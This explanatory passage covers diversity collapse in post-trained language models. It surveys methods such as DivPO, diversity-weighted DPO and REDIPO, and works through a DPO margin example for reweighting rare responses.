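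Schaeffer and colleagues cite *Homogenization effects of large language models on human creative ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) among several works that support the concern about human creativity. They argue that testing this concern properly requires knowing how varied people's answers to the same requests would be without a model.

### Training for creative variety

Preference training can increase variety if developers change which responses it favours. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), by Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), builds preference pairs that favour rare but high-quality responses. Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, add terms to the DPO loss that account for how much a response differs from others.

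The DPO formula shows how extra weight on rare responses could work. Suppose 80% of raters prefer a common story and 20% prefer a rare one. At β = 0.1, the loss is lowest when training has moved the log-odds 13.9 nats towards the common story. If the developer gives *w* times as much weight to each comparison that the rare story wins, the best margin becomes

$$m = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{0.8}{0.2\,w}$$

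Doubling the weight halves the margin to 6.9 nats, and a weight of 4 reduces it to zero, so the trained model produces the two stories in the same ratio as the reference policy. A larger β would also shrink the margin, but it would weaken every other preference, including those against incoherent stories.

Favouring rare responses in every pair carries a different risk. The DPO loss keeps pushing the model towards them, and with enough training they could become the new default. Developers could avoid this by sampling new responses during training and updating which ones count as rare.

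Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, look for rare responses in the base model. Their method, REDIPO, samples answers from the base and instruction-trained versions of a model, then has the trained version rewrite the base model's answers to remove their rough wording. It discards answers that are unsafe or don't follow the instructions, and builds DPO pairs that favour the remaining answers that add something different. The base model thus supplies ideas that the trained model may no longer produce.

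*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* reports that models lose variety during SFT and that larger models lose more. To reduce this loss, its method annotates pre-training documents with descriptions of their meaning, so that the model learns how common different kinds of content are. Later training aims to preserve that range while teaching the model to follow instructions.

These methods could still miss the kinds of sameness that readers care about. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, found that stories' emotional arcs and types of opening became less varied even with training methods designed to preserve variety. Developers usually test such methods by measuring differences in wording or embedding distance. Stories with different characters and settings can score high on these measures even if they all begin with the weather and end in a reconciliation.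 The paper's preliminary explanation is that training picks up and amplifies preferences that are only implicit in the data. If so, a developer who rewards variety in one feature of a story may still see the others become less varied.
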